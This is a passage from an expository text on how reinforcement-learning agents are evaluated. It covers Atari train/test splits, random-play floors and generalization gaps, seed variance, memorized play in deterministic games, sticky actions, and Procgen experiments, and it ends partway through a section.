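Varying a familiar problem leaves one source of bias, because researchers still choose the problem and how it varies. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) considered a handful of adjustable benchmarks inadequate for measuring general ability. They wanted test problems that were varied, interesting and made by someone other than the experimenters. They pointed out that researchers had built most of the competition problems, and that Mountain Car and Acrobot were still in common use. Commercial games for the Atari 2600 console, which companies had made for entertainment, met all three requirements.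 Their software let a program play these games by receiving the screen image and sending joystick movements.

The paper also proposed using the games in a way that answered the concerns of Whiteson and colleagues. Designers would develop and tune an algorithm on a few games, then test it on games they had not used. Ideally they would run the test only once and make no changes afterwards. The five tuning games were Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. To choose the test games, Bellemare and his co-authors began with 381 titles listed on Wikipedia. They kept the 123 that met conditions such as having a single-player mode and running in their software, then drew 50 of those at random.

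As in the 2011 experiment, the agents learned each test game from scratch. An agent practised a game for 5,000 episodes, then played it for 500 more with learning switched off. The designer had not used the test games for tuning, but each agent had already trained in the game it was scored on. The score was therefore a held-out result for the algorithm but a training-environment result for the policy.

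The split did reveal a weakness in one method, DISCO, which was designed to find the moving objects on the screen, sort them into classes and describe their positions and velocities to the learning algorithm. DISCO performed reasonably well on the tuning games. In Space Invaders it averaged 239 points, close to the 250 of BASS, a method that recorded which colours appeared in which parts of the screen and was generally the best of the five. Bellemare and colleagues reported that DISCO's performance fell dramatically on the unseen games. In Battle Zone, for example, it scored 0, while random play scored 2,920 and the other four learning methods all scored more than 12,000. It also scored 0 in River Raid and Time Pilot, where random play scored 1,609 and 3,459.

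Over all 55 games, DISCO was significantly better than BASS in 5 and worse in 48. That comparison alone does not prove that DISCO performed worse outside the five tuning games, because it had also trailed BASS in all of those. Its scores of zero are stronger evidence, since it had beaten random play in every tuning game. Performance may have fallen because DISCO's object detector relied on fixed limits, such as a maximum of ten classes, that suited the tuning games better than the others. The scores do not establish the cause, but they show that anyone who had seen only the tuning games would have overrated the method.

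### How the split eroded

No third party enforced the Atari split, so anyone could download the test games, tune an algorithm on them and publish the result. An evaluator who can generate new wind conditions can also replace a test set that designers know too well, but the standard Atari collection had only about 60 games, and each new paper reported scores on them.

In 2017, Machado and colleagues found that researchers had applied the split inconsistently. Some chose hyperparameters using the entire collection of games, while others optimized them separately for each game, the practice that Whiteson and his co-authors had criticized in 2009. Researchers often compared results from these different procedures without mentioning the difference. If two methods score equally, one that uses the same settings for every game has passed a harder test than one tuned separately for each.

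Researchers may have drifted away from the split because an algorithm tuned on the test games tends to score higher, so those who kept to the split were at a disadvantage when readers compared results. Saving computation is a less likely reason, since tuning on five games takes less computation than tuning on sixty. Machado and colleagues recorded the practice but did not survey researchers' motives, so this explanation is an inference. They called for a return to separate tuning and test games, and used the original five for tuning in their own experiments.

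### Why weak learning cannot be the whole explanation

Poor learning was probably not the only reason researchers tested agents in their training environments instead of trying harder tests. Sutton's agents had learned Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World by 1996, and the 2011 experiment shows that researchers could produce more than a hundred variants of each and get clear differences between methods. In the same paper, Whiteson and colleagues wrote that others had already suggested evaluation on several environments, but that it was still not common practice.

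Researchers could also test frozen policies if the variants had enough in common. They could train the helicopter policies in one wind and test them in another, and the results were informative because the policies had learned to fly well in the wind they trained in. Researchers could have made such tests routine on small problems years before they did so on video games.

Other reasons must therefore have contributed. Researchers mostly wanted to compare learning algorithms, and a shared, unchanging benchmark let them compare new results with old ones. A secret test required an organizer everyone trusted, and even an open test required the field to agree on which variations mattered. No source measures how much each reason influenced researchers, but all of them applied even to problems that agents could learn easily. Difficulty was a further obstacle with Atari games, because in 15 of the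 55 games none of the learning methods of 2012 could beat simple strategies such as pressing the same button throughout.

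## Why a test score says little about an agent that has not learned

An agent that has learned nothing scores about as well as random play on both its training levels and new ones, so its generalization gap is close to zero, as it would be for an agent whose skill carried over perfectly. A held-out score is therefore informative about generalization only if the agent does clearly better than random play on its training levels.

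### How the random floor limits the gap

Let R(train) and R(test) be a policy's average returns on the training and held-out levels, so that the gap is R(train) − R(test), and let F(train) and F(test) be the random floors on the same levels. If the policy does at least as well as random play on the held-out levels, R(test) is at least F(test), and so

gap ≤ R(train) − F(test).

Suppose random play averages −8 in the mazes, because it sometimes reaches the cheese by chance. An agent that averages −7.5 on its training mazes can then have a gap of at most 0.5 between its training and test scores, even if nothing it learned is useful elsewhere. An agent that averages 7 on its training mazes could have a gap of up to 15.

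Measurement error makes the weak agent even harder to judge. If each average has a standard error of 0.2, the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. A gap of 0.5 is less than two standard errors, so the tester could not reliably tell a complete failure to generalize from a complete success.

For an agent that has learned nothing and still plays at random, R(train) equals F(train) and R(test) equals F(test). Its gap is F(train) − F(test), which is zero if the two floors are the same. They may not be. If the held-out mazes happen to be larger, random play might average −8 on the training mazes and −9 on the held-out ones, and an untrained agent would have a gap of 1. Easier held-out mazes would have the opposite effect and could hide a real loss. An exact formula keeps the floors separate from what the agent learned:

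gap = [R(train) − F(train)] − [R(test) − F(test)] + [F(train) − F(test)].

The gap between an agent's training and test scores is the sum of two differences. The first is the agent's advantage over random play on the training levels minus its advantage on the held-out levels. The second is random play's score on the training levels minus its score on the held-out levels.

A policy can easily do worse than random play on the held-out levels, and then the upper limit on the gap fails too. In the Atari game H.E.R.O., Bellemare and colleagues found that random play averaged 712 points, while an agent that held down any single control scored 0. A maze agent that always heads for the upper right corner might get stuck behind a wall in most new mazes and earn −10, while random play sometimes finds the cheese. The agent's gap could then exceed R(train) − F(test), and the only firm limit is R(train)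 minus the lowest possible return.

### Atari games that the first learners could not play

Bellemare and colleagues compared their five learning methods with three agents that learned nothing. One chose a random action on every frame, another used the best single action for the whole game, and the third held one action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. No learning method could beat these simple strategies in 15 of the 55 games.

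In some of the 15 games, such as Tennis and Double Dunk, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that did not play lost no points. Winning a point in Tennis takes a fairly elaborate series of actions, but simple behaviour is enough to avoid losing any. An agent that did not play would probably also score about zero on a redesigned court, so a test there would show no gap between its training and test scores. Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, seemed to Bellemare and colleagues to require high-level planning far beyond what their methods could do.

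Even agents that had learned something often scored too low for their scores to fall much in a new environment. In Seaquest, the best learner averaged 665 points, against 451 for the best of the simple agents and 5,132 for a search algorithm that could try out moves in a copy of the game before choosing one. In Asterix, the three scores were 987, 650 and 290,700. The search algorithm had an unfair advantage because it could look ahead and took about 15 seconds over each decision, but its scores show how many points the learners had missed.

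In H.E.R.O., by contrast, the best learner averaged 6,459 points, about nine times the random score and slightly more than a human beginner's 6,087. If someone had built new levels for the game, that agent's score on them would have been informative. The floor argument therefore applies to some of the early Atari results much more than to others.

### Training runs that failed by chance

Neural networks later raised Atari scores considerably, but training remained unreliable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained agents on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. They ran the algorithm TRPO ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the chance events during training. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each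 group. The two learning curves differed so much that a significance test indicated two different distributions, and a reader could easily have taken them for the results of two different algorithms.

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported the same effect and added that several known codebases included tools for finding the best random seed. Henderson and colleagues also noted that some published results covered only the best of several runs or averaged fewer than five runs.

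Small design choices could also determine whether an agent learned at all. The algorithm PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah with a network of two 64-unit layers, but −1,180 when only the layer sizes were changed, to 400 and 300 units. On Hopper, in which a one-legged body learns to hop, the same change reduced the score from 2,790 to 61. Three published implementations of TRPO with the same network size scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

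In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Alex Irpan (2018), a researcher at Google, gives the example of Pendulum, a task with three input numbers and one output, in which the agent has to balance a pendulum upright. The reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches the vertical, so the agent gets constant guidance. After Irpan had fixed all the known bugs, three of ten runs still failed, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Irpan remarked that a 30% failure rate "counts as working". Irpan also quotes Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, who wrote that a mistake in the code or poor tuning was very likely to produce a policy "even worse than random", and that even a well-tuned algorithm would produce a bad policy 30% of the time.

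Failed runs make an algorithm's average gap misleading. Suppose each successful run has a gap of 6 and each failed run has a gap of 0. If seven of ten runs succeed, the average gap is 4.2, but if only three succeed, it is 1.8. The less reliable algorithm appears to generalize better, although its successful policies lose just as much on new levels. A researcher can avoid this mistake by reporting each run's training and held-out returns.

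The choice of training levels can cause a similar failure. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020) trained agents on some of a game's five levels and then tested them on all five. In most of the games, the agents won nearly every time on their training levels, so the other levels were a meaningful test. In Zelda, however, one level was so hard that agents with it in their training set failed to learn a good policy for any level. Their results on the remaining levels were therefore little evidence of whether the algorithm could generalize.

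### Measuring the floor

Researchers rarely reported a random agent's score alongside the generalization gap. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measured that score for eight games from Procgen, a suite that generates new game levels from random seeds. Keshari used PPO to train six agents per game, three with each of two network designs, for 8 million steps on 200 levels. Each trained agent then played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels, and a random agent played the same levels.

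The agents clearly beat random play on the held-out levels in five of the eight games. In two more, bigfish and bossfight, every run scored above the floor, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. The last game, heist, pays 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. On its held-out levels, the trained agents averaged 2.88 and random play averaged 3.15, so they completed about 29% and 32% of the levels, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (agents minus random play) ran from −0.86 to 0.31, so the agents may have had a small advantage, but Keshari could not distinguish their play from chance.

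On heist's training levels, the agents averaged 4.42 and random play 3.54. The exact formula gives

gap = (4.42 − 3.54) − (2.88 − 3.15) + (3.54 − 3.15) = 0.88 + 0.27 + 0.39 = 1.54.

There was only weak evidence that the agents had learned to play even the levels they trained on. Their advantage of 0.88 on those levels was not statistically significant after Keshari corrected for testing eight games, and a quarter of the 1.54 gap is the difference between the two floors. The gap therefore doesn't show that the agents mastered the training levels and failed to generalize.

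Keshari extended training to 25 million steps in three of the games. These are the average returns and the random floors (gaps calculated before rounding):

| Game | Training steps | Return on training levels | Return on held-out levels | Gap | Floor, training levels | Floor, held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 8 million | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.54 | 3.15 |
| Heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.54 | 3.15 |
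| Starpilot | 8 million | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Starpilot | 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Fruitbot | 8 million | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | −2.43 | −2.66 |
| Fruitbot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 | −2.43 | −2.66 |

In heist, the longer runs raised the training score well above the floor but left the held-out score at chance. The gap between the two scores more than doubled, although the agents with less training had not generalized any better. Their gap was smaller because they had learned less that could fail to transfer.

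In starpilot, the gap rose from about zero to 2.11 while the held-out return increased by half. Someone who chose the policy with the smaller gap would pick the weaker one. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16 and made about 381 policy updates instead of 1,953, so the additional steps may not account for all of the differences.

Keshari's agents were weaker than those from standard Procgen training, but better agents may also be at chance on new heist levels. Keshari points out that the held-out curve for heist published by Procgen's developers ends near 2, which is close to the random floor.

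The floor also affects comparisons between methods. After 25 million steps on heist, one network design had a gap of 4.47 and the other 3.41. The difference was statistically significant, but both designs had held-out scores near chance, and just over a third of the difference came from the training scores. Keshari describes such a result as a real measurement but weak evidence about generalization, though a paper could have presented it as evidence that the design with the smaller gap generalizes better.

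Random play is also a low standard. Procgen's developers used a stricter one, the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen. In dodgeball this blind policy scores about 1.5. Keshari's agents averaged 1.09 on held-out levels, which was significantly above the random floor of 0.47 but below the blind policy's score. In coinrun the agents averaged almost the same on training levels (5.74) as on held-out ones (5.72). The blind policy scores about 5, so much of their score may have come from behaviour that works without looking at the level, such as moving steadily in one direction. Such behaviour would transfer to new levels even if the agent had not learned to respond to what it sees.

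### Sampling an action or taking the likeliest one

During a test, the program can either sample an action from the policy's probabilities or always take the likeliest one, which researchers call *greedy* evaluation. Keshari tested the same trained networks both ways and sometimes reached opposite conclusions. In the game miner, the agents averaged 5.93 on held-out levels when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they acted greedily, while random play scored 1.17. All six runs beat random play with sampling and fell below it with greedy actions.

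The maze shows how greedy play can do worse than chance. Suppose that on one square the policy gives a 40% probability to moving right and 20% to each other direction, and that on the square to its right it gives 40% to moving left. A greedy agent that reaches either square will step back and forth between them until time runs out. In a game without randomness, any policy that always picks the same action in the same state will loop forever once it returns to an earlier state. An agent that samples its actions or moves at random will soon leave the two squares. Keshari considers a similar explanation plausible for miner but did not isolate the cause.

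Another possible cause is that many of Procgen's 15 actions are duplicates. Miner, for example, has three actions that all move the player left. If a policy gives each of these a probability of 20%, moving up 25% and moving down 15%, the total probability of moving left is 60%, but the most likely single action is up. Keshari tested this explanation by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most likely move. This changed the choice on 38% of the steps in miner, but the held-out score was still only 0.47. Duplicates are therefore probably not the main cause, although Keshari's grouping missed actions that are equivalent only in some situations.

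Greedy play can also raise the score. In fruitbot, it raised the held-out score from 22.89 to 25.79, perhaps because sampling sometimes replaces a good move with a bad one. Because greedy play can raise or lower the score, no fixed correction can convert a sampled score into a greedy one.

The upper limit on the gap also fails for greedy play in heist. After 25 million steps, the greedy agents averaged 3.55 on training levels, almost exactly the floor of 3.54. If they had matched random play on the held-out levels, their gap would have been 3.55 − 3.15 = 0.40. They averaged only 0.92 there, so the gap was about 2.6. A training score at the floor does not by itself prove that a policy is still random, because a policy that plays some training levels well and gets stuck on others could have the same average.

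Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions when testing agents trained with PPO or related methods. In nine of them, the code that called the test did not explicitly choose sampling. Sampling is reasonable because it tests the policy that the algorithm trained, and Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. But readers need to know how actions were chosen to interpret a score, especially when the policy gives several actions similar probabilities.

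Running a random agent takes only minutes and is a more direct way to check whether a policy has learned than measuring its *entropy*, which is highest when every action has the same probability. In miner, the policies had 77% of the maximum entropy, which might misleadingly suggest that they were still acting almost at random, but their sampled scores were far above the floor. About two thirds of the entropy came from uncertainty between actions with identical effects.

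### Tape, a benchmark with low scores on both sets

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which the difference between training and held-out scores is hard to interpret without a random agent's score for comparison. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then a rule updates the whole row. The rule determines each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The agent cannot see which rule is in force, and it succeeds if every cell is 0 within 32 steps.

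Pan trained seven kinds of agent on one set of rules and tested them on 30 others. The agents succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of episodes with the training rules and 3.6% to 5.6% with the held-out rules. Pan takes the drop of two to three percentage points as evidence that the agents did not cope well with a change of rule.

Pan does not report how often random play succeeds, but the rate can't be zero for every rule. Rule 0 turns every cell to 0, so any agent succeeds on the first step. Rule 128 keeps a cell at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so every run of 1s shrinks from both ends and random play will almost always succeed. A single rule as easy as rule 0 among the 30 held-out rules would add 3.3 percentage points to every agent's success rate, which is more than the drop Pan found. The success rate of random play could therefore account for much of the agents' success, and a different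 share of easy rules in the two sets could account for the drop.

The held-out rules also seem to have been unusually hard. Pan classified 22 of the 30 as chaotic, meaning the row keeps changing irregularly. A planning program that knew the rule succeeded in 18.7% of episodes in the main evaluation. In a small additional test with one episode per held-out rule, it succeeded in 2 of 30 episodes and in none of the 22 with chaotic rules. Pan also trained agents on a single chaotic rule and tested them on the same rule, and they never succeeded with either of the two rules tried. A low score on other chaotic rules can't show that such agents fail to generalize, because they failed even on the chaotic rules they had practiced.

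Pan also measured the average share of cells still wrong at the end of an episode, which might have provided a more sensitive comparison. But for every agent, this share equals one minus the success rate to three decimal places, as it would if every failed episode ended with all 32 cells wrong. In the experiments with a single chaotic rule, about half of the cells were wrong. Pan attributes the match to failures ending with nearly all cells wrong, but does not explain why the two sets of results differ so much.

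The most successful program in the benchmark had the largest drop. It kept a list of possible rules, used each observed change to work out which remained likely, and chose its moves accordingly. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes with the training rules and 20.2% with the held-out ones, a drop of 7.2 points. The drop alone would rank it as the worst of Pan's programs at generalizing, but it succeeded with held-out rules more than three times as often as any of the seven learning agents.

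Pan's smaller version of the task, with 16 cells and 16 steps, would probably be a better test of generalization. Every rule was solvable in principle. When an agent designed to infer the current rule from recent observations trained on either of the two chaotic rules alone, it succeeded in about 95% of episodes with that rule. A drop from such a score would be much easier to interpret.

### Whether training failures explain the custom

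Researchers may have left policies untested in new environments because agents could not yet solve the ones they trained in. This explanation is an inference, since no researcher seems to have stated it outright.

Irpan comes closest to making this argument. Irpan reports hearing that Universe, OpenAI's large collection of games and other programs for training general agents, "was too difficult to solve, so not much got done". Elsewhere, Irpan defends game-playing projects that had simplified their task, asking why anyone would work on a hard problem without knowing that the easier one is solvable. If researchers generally thought this way, they would have wanted an agent to master one game before trying unfamiliar ones. But Irpan was explaining why projects start small, and discusses overfitting and unstable training as separate problems.

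Other writers connect poor training performance with testing in the training environment, but don't claim that the first caused the second. *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, an essay on a blog at the Technion in Israel, describes a pessimistic view that reinforcement learning works only with huge amounts of data and on problems "where the test set itself can be overfitted". Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised and that agents could now generalize to unseen domains. Packer and colleagues and Cobbe and colleagues described the custom of testing in the training environment, but did not give poor training performance as the reason for it.

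Like the earlier helicopter tests, some results with neural networks count against a purely technical explanation. Irpan describes a 2017 experiment in which pairs of agents learned to play laser tag against each other. The experimenters repeated the training with five random seeds, and in each run the agents learned to approach and shoot their opponents. Agents from different runs performed much worse when matched against each other. The agents had learned enough for this test to be informative, and it revealed a serious weakness before such tests were routine.

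Training failures are therefore a plausible reason for postponing tests on new levels in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where agents scored barely above random play. They explain the delay much less well in games such as H.E.R.O., where agents already scored far above random play in 2012.

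## Memorized play in games that never change

A score far above random play shows that an agent has learned something, but in a game that never changes, it doesn't show what the agent has learned. The agent may choose each action from what it sees on the screen (*closed-loop* control), or it may repeat a fixed sequence of joystick moves that happened to work, without using the screen (*open-loop* control). Both could earn high scores in the original Atari software because the games were fully deterministic.

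People who played these games on a console rarely noticed that they were deterministic. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that many games computed a random-looking series of numbers from a starting value. The console could not supply a new starting value each time, so programmers stored one in the game and had the game draw a number on every frame, even during the title screen. People waited different lengths of time before starting to play, so each game began at a different point in the series. A program that always starts on the same frame gets the same numbers in every game.

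### The Brute

Some of the co-authors of Machado and colleagues wrote a program called the Brute to exploit this. The Brute stores its experience in a *history tree*. A history is the series of actions and screens since the episode began, and each action the Brute tries adds a branch. It learns as follows:

1. It starts at the root of the tree and follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far.
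2. Occasionally it takes a random action instead. If this leads to a history it has never visited, it has no values to guide it and plays at random until the episode ends.
3. It then works backwards from the end of the episode and updates the value of every action it took.
4. In the next episode it follows the highest values, so it replays the new sequence if that earned more than the old one.

The update in step 3 is

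q(h, a) = r + max over actions b of q(h′, b),

where r is the reward for action a after history h, and h′ is the history that results. Actions that the Brute has never tried have a value of minus infinity. Because the game is deterministic, a single trial is enough to establish what an action does. The value q(h, a) is therefore the most reward that the Brute has found by taking a at that point, and the true maximum can only be higher.

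In the cheese maze, suppose the Brute first reaches the cheese by luck after 60 moves, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. In a later episode it replays the first 19 moves, takes a random action on move 20, wanders, and reaches the cheese on move 40. The new action on move 20 led to the cheese in 21 moves, so its value is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9. The old action led to it in 41 moves, so its value is 10 − 4.1 = 5.9. The Brute now replays the 40-move route, which has a return of 6. It has learned nothing about walls, and it treats two routes to the same square as different histories.

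The Brute takes random actions less often at histories it has visited many times, so its opening moves stabilize and its search shifts to later parts of the game.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms on the five Atari games set aside for tuning. The first was DQN, and the second was Sarsa, an older method of learning action values, combined with Blob-PROST, a set of hand-designed features that describe the relative positions of coloured shapes on the screen. Each program played 50 million frames, and its score was its average over the last 100 training episodes. The Brute scored highest in two games. It averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, against 4,173 for Sarsa and 3,501 for DQN, and 1,432 points in Space Invaders, about twice the score of either of the others.

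The Brute came last in the other three. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it averaged 1.1 points, while both learning algorithms averaged about 32. Random play scores zero in Freeway, so the Brute probably had few successful crossings to replay. Bellemare and colleagues had reported a worse result for learning methods in 2015, using a different evaluation protocol. In their comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

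A later experiment shows how little skill a fixed game can require. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program for Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The program copied the game at every frame and tried each of the five actions until it found a sequence that scored. The paper estimates that an agent that only repeated what the search had found would score between 32 and 36 points with the frog's four lives.

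### Changing the starting point

Researchers knew about the problem and tried several remedies. DQN's developers began each test episode with up to 30 actions that did nothing, so that the agent took over at slightly different moments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver worried that an agent could still "learn to remember sequences of actions without much need to generalize", so they also tested agents from 100 points in each game taken from a human expert's play.

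Van Hasselt and colleagues measured scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Over 49 games, DQN's median was 93.5% after the do-nothing starts and 47.5% from the human starting points. An improved version, Double DQN, scored 114.7% and 88.4%. Episodes lasted up to 5 minutes after the do-nothing starts and up to 30 from the human starting points, and an agent that took over in the middle of a game could not earn the points already scored. Because of these differences, DQN's drop can't be read as the share of its score that came from memorized play. They concluded that Double DQN's solutions did not exploit the games' determinism.

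Changing the starting point still leaves the rest of the game deterministic. With at most 30 do-nothing actions, there are only 31 possible starts, so a program like the Brute can learn a separate sequence of actions for each. Machado and colleagues noted that the do-nothing actions have no effect in Freeway.

Hausknecht and Stone looked for a kind of randomness that would hurt memorizing agents but not others. They tested two sets of neural networks that they had evolved on 61 games by repeatedly selecting and varying the best players. One set had evolved in deterministic games and was known to memorize action sequences. The other had evolved with one action in 200 replaced by a random one. Long random delays at the start hurt both sets. Random actions during play ruined the memorizing networks' performance, even at a rate of one in 200. Repeating the agent's last action at random moments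 hurt them just as much but had very little effect on the other set.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues built a similar rule into the Atari software and called it *sticky actions*. On each frame t, the agent requests an action a(t), and the game executes

A(t) = a(t) with probability 1 − ς, or A(t − 1) with probability ς,

where A(t − 1) is the action the game executed on the previous frame and ς is the *stickiness*. They recommended ς = 0.25. If the agent switches to a new action and keeps requesting it, the probability that the switch takes effect exactly k frames late is ςᵏ(1 − ς). At 0.25, the switch is immediate 75% of the time and one frame late about 19% of the time, and the average delay is a third of a frame.

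An agent that responds to the screen can easily cope with this. In these experiments agents chose a new action every five frames, so the chance that a choice never took effect was 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. But a memorized sequence depends on exact timing. If the sequence changes action 100 times, the chance that every change takes effect immediately is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Once a delay alters the screen, the Brute has probably never encountered the resulting history, so it has to play at random.

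The table shows the scores that Machado and colleagues obtained with and without sticky actions. The last column gives the scores that van Hasselt and colleagues measured for random play without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, fixed | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 210 |
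| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 364 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 68 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 | 148 |

The Brute fell almost to the level of random play in every game. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and changed by 3% or less in the others. Sarsa lost up to 19%, a noticeable drop but much smaller than the Brute's.

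This simple change seemed to resolve the worry that high scores came from memorized sequences, because it destroyed such sequences and left DQN's scores nearly intact. Many researchers adopted it. MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games, has a stickiness of 0.1, and *β-DQN* (2025) explains that this avoids behaviour that repeats action sequences "rather than learning policies that generalize". Not all researchers adopted it, though. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for agents in random environments, still uses Atari games without added randomness as its example of a fully deterministic environment.

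However, all three programs in the experiment trained with sticky actions from the start, and their scores came from training episodes. DQN's steady scores therefore show that it can learn a slightly unpredictable game about as well as a predictable one, and they rule out a fixed sequence of moves as the explanation. They don't show how DQN would do in a situation unlike those it had practised, because the delay of a frame or two that sticky actions cause rarely produces one.

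### Agents that watch the screen and still memorize

An agent can react to everything it sees and still have learned only one layout. For example, it might have learned to go left at the junction beside the red wall without learning anything about junctions in general. If a sticky action pushes it one square off course, it will recognize where it is and return to its route.

*ToyBox* found both general and specific skills in agents trained on a rebuilt version of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The agents could return balls launched at angles they had probably never seen, so they had not simply memorized a sequence. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and clears many bricks quickly, and some researchers had suggested that agents understood this trick. The experimenters gave the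 agents walls with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick. The agents kept sending the ball to their usual spot wherever the tunnel was. One agent favoured the right side and another the centre column.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced more than 200 variations on Atari games, such as new colours or simpler rules, and found that current agents still largely failed to adapt to changes that people would find trivial.

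In 2018, Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether added randomness can prevent or reveal this kind of memorization. They used their grid mazes, where they could control precisely what the agents had seen. The simplest maze was an empty 9 × 9 room, and the harder ones were 13 × 13 rooms with scattered blocks or winding corridors. Each maze contained two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode. An agent that had not taken the key after 200 steps lost a point. The maximum return was therefore 2.1, and an untrained agent could expect a negative return.

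For each condition, the researchers ran 20 training jobs with varied network designs and reported those with the best training scores, to exclude runs that had failed by chance. During training, a separate copy of the agent played held-out mazes, and the learner received no data from them. The table's second and third columns show the best three agents' average returns in the empty rooms.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training mazes | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training mazes | Random rewards, new mazes |
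|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the perfect training scores hid a difference between network designs as well as the effect of the number of mazes. The agents in the table used convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to every part of the image. After training on 1,000 mazes, both these and simpler, fully connected networks scored 2.1 on the training mazes, but on new mazes the convolutional networks scored 2.0 and the fully connected ones only 1.6. This is probably because an object is worth the same wherever it lies, and a convolutional network doesn't have to learn this separately for each position.

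The last two columns come from a test of how much the agents could memorize. In each training maze, the experimenters reversed the sign of each object's reward with a probability of one half, and kept the result fixed for that maze. An object worth +1 in one maze might be worth -1 in the next, so an agent could do well only by recognizing the maze and remembering which objects were good there. Agents did this almost perfectly for 1,000 mazes. They inevitably did badly on new mazes, since they had learned no rule that applied there.

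### Why added randomness missed it

Zhang and colleagues then took agents that had trained without added randomness and retested them on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting squares or both. In the empty rooms, agents trained on only 10 mazes kept their high scores, although they failed on new mazes. Raising the stickiness did not expose this failure, because at any level agents trained on 10 mazes scored almost the same as agents trained on 10,000.

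The routes of individual agents suggest why. One agent, trained on ten mazes with corridors, stepped back and carried on when a sticky action pushed it a square too far. It sampled its actions from its policy's probabilities, so during training it had often strayed a little from its best route and learned what to do on nearby squares. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "soft" lookup table, which tolerates small errors. On a new maze, the same agent took one object and then stayed in a corner for the rest of the 200 steps.

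Sticky actions could even favour the wrong agent in a single episode. In one case, they happened to carry an agent trained on 10,000 mazes into a penalty object, and it finished about a point behind the agent trained on ten mazes when both ran the same maze. Such chance effects should even out over many episodes, but they add noise and don't help identify which agent has memorized its mazes.

Random starting squares were a better test, but not a reliable one. When the ten-maze agent began in an unfamiliar part of a maze it normally solved, it got stuck in a corner until time ran out. But an agent that had memorized 1,000 mazes with random rewards could find its way from anywhere. It had learned the general skill of navigating and had memorized which objects were good in each maze. A new starting square did not test this memorization, because the objects and their values stayed the same.

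Adding randomness during training did not prevent overfitting either. Random starts and sticky actions each slightly improved returns on new mazes, but agents in the empty rooms could still fit the random rewards almost perfectly. In the rooms with blocks, combining them made many mazes harder to memorize, but serious overfitting remained. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended separate training and test levels even for environments that are already random.

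The maze experiment undermines the inference from sticky actions. An agent that keeps its score when its actions sometimes stick may have learned the game, or may have memorized it in a way that tolerates small disturbances. The experiment does not prove that DQN had memorized its Atari games, because the mazes were much smaller and simpler and no Atari agent was tested.

### The same games with the levels in a fixed order

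An experiment with Procgen, the suite of generated games, came closer to the Atari setting. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) argued that the real problem is that agents keep meeting almost identical states, which sticky actions address only superficially. To show how much this repetition matters, they fixed the order of levels in games that normally draw a new level for each episode.

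Every training episode began on the same first level. Each time an agent completed a level, it moved on to the next in a fixed sequence, and the episode ended when it failed. An episode could continue indefinitely, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. The experimenters used Procgen's easier setting so that agents could make progress. They then tested the agents on levels in random order, with the same rules, controls and level generator.

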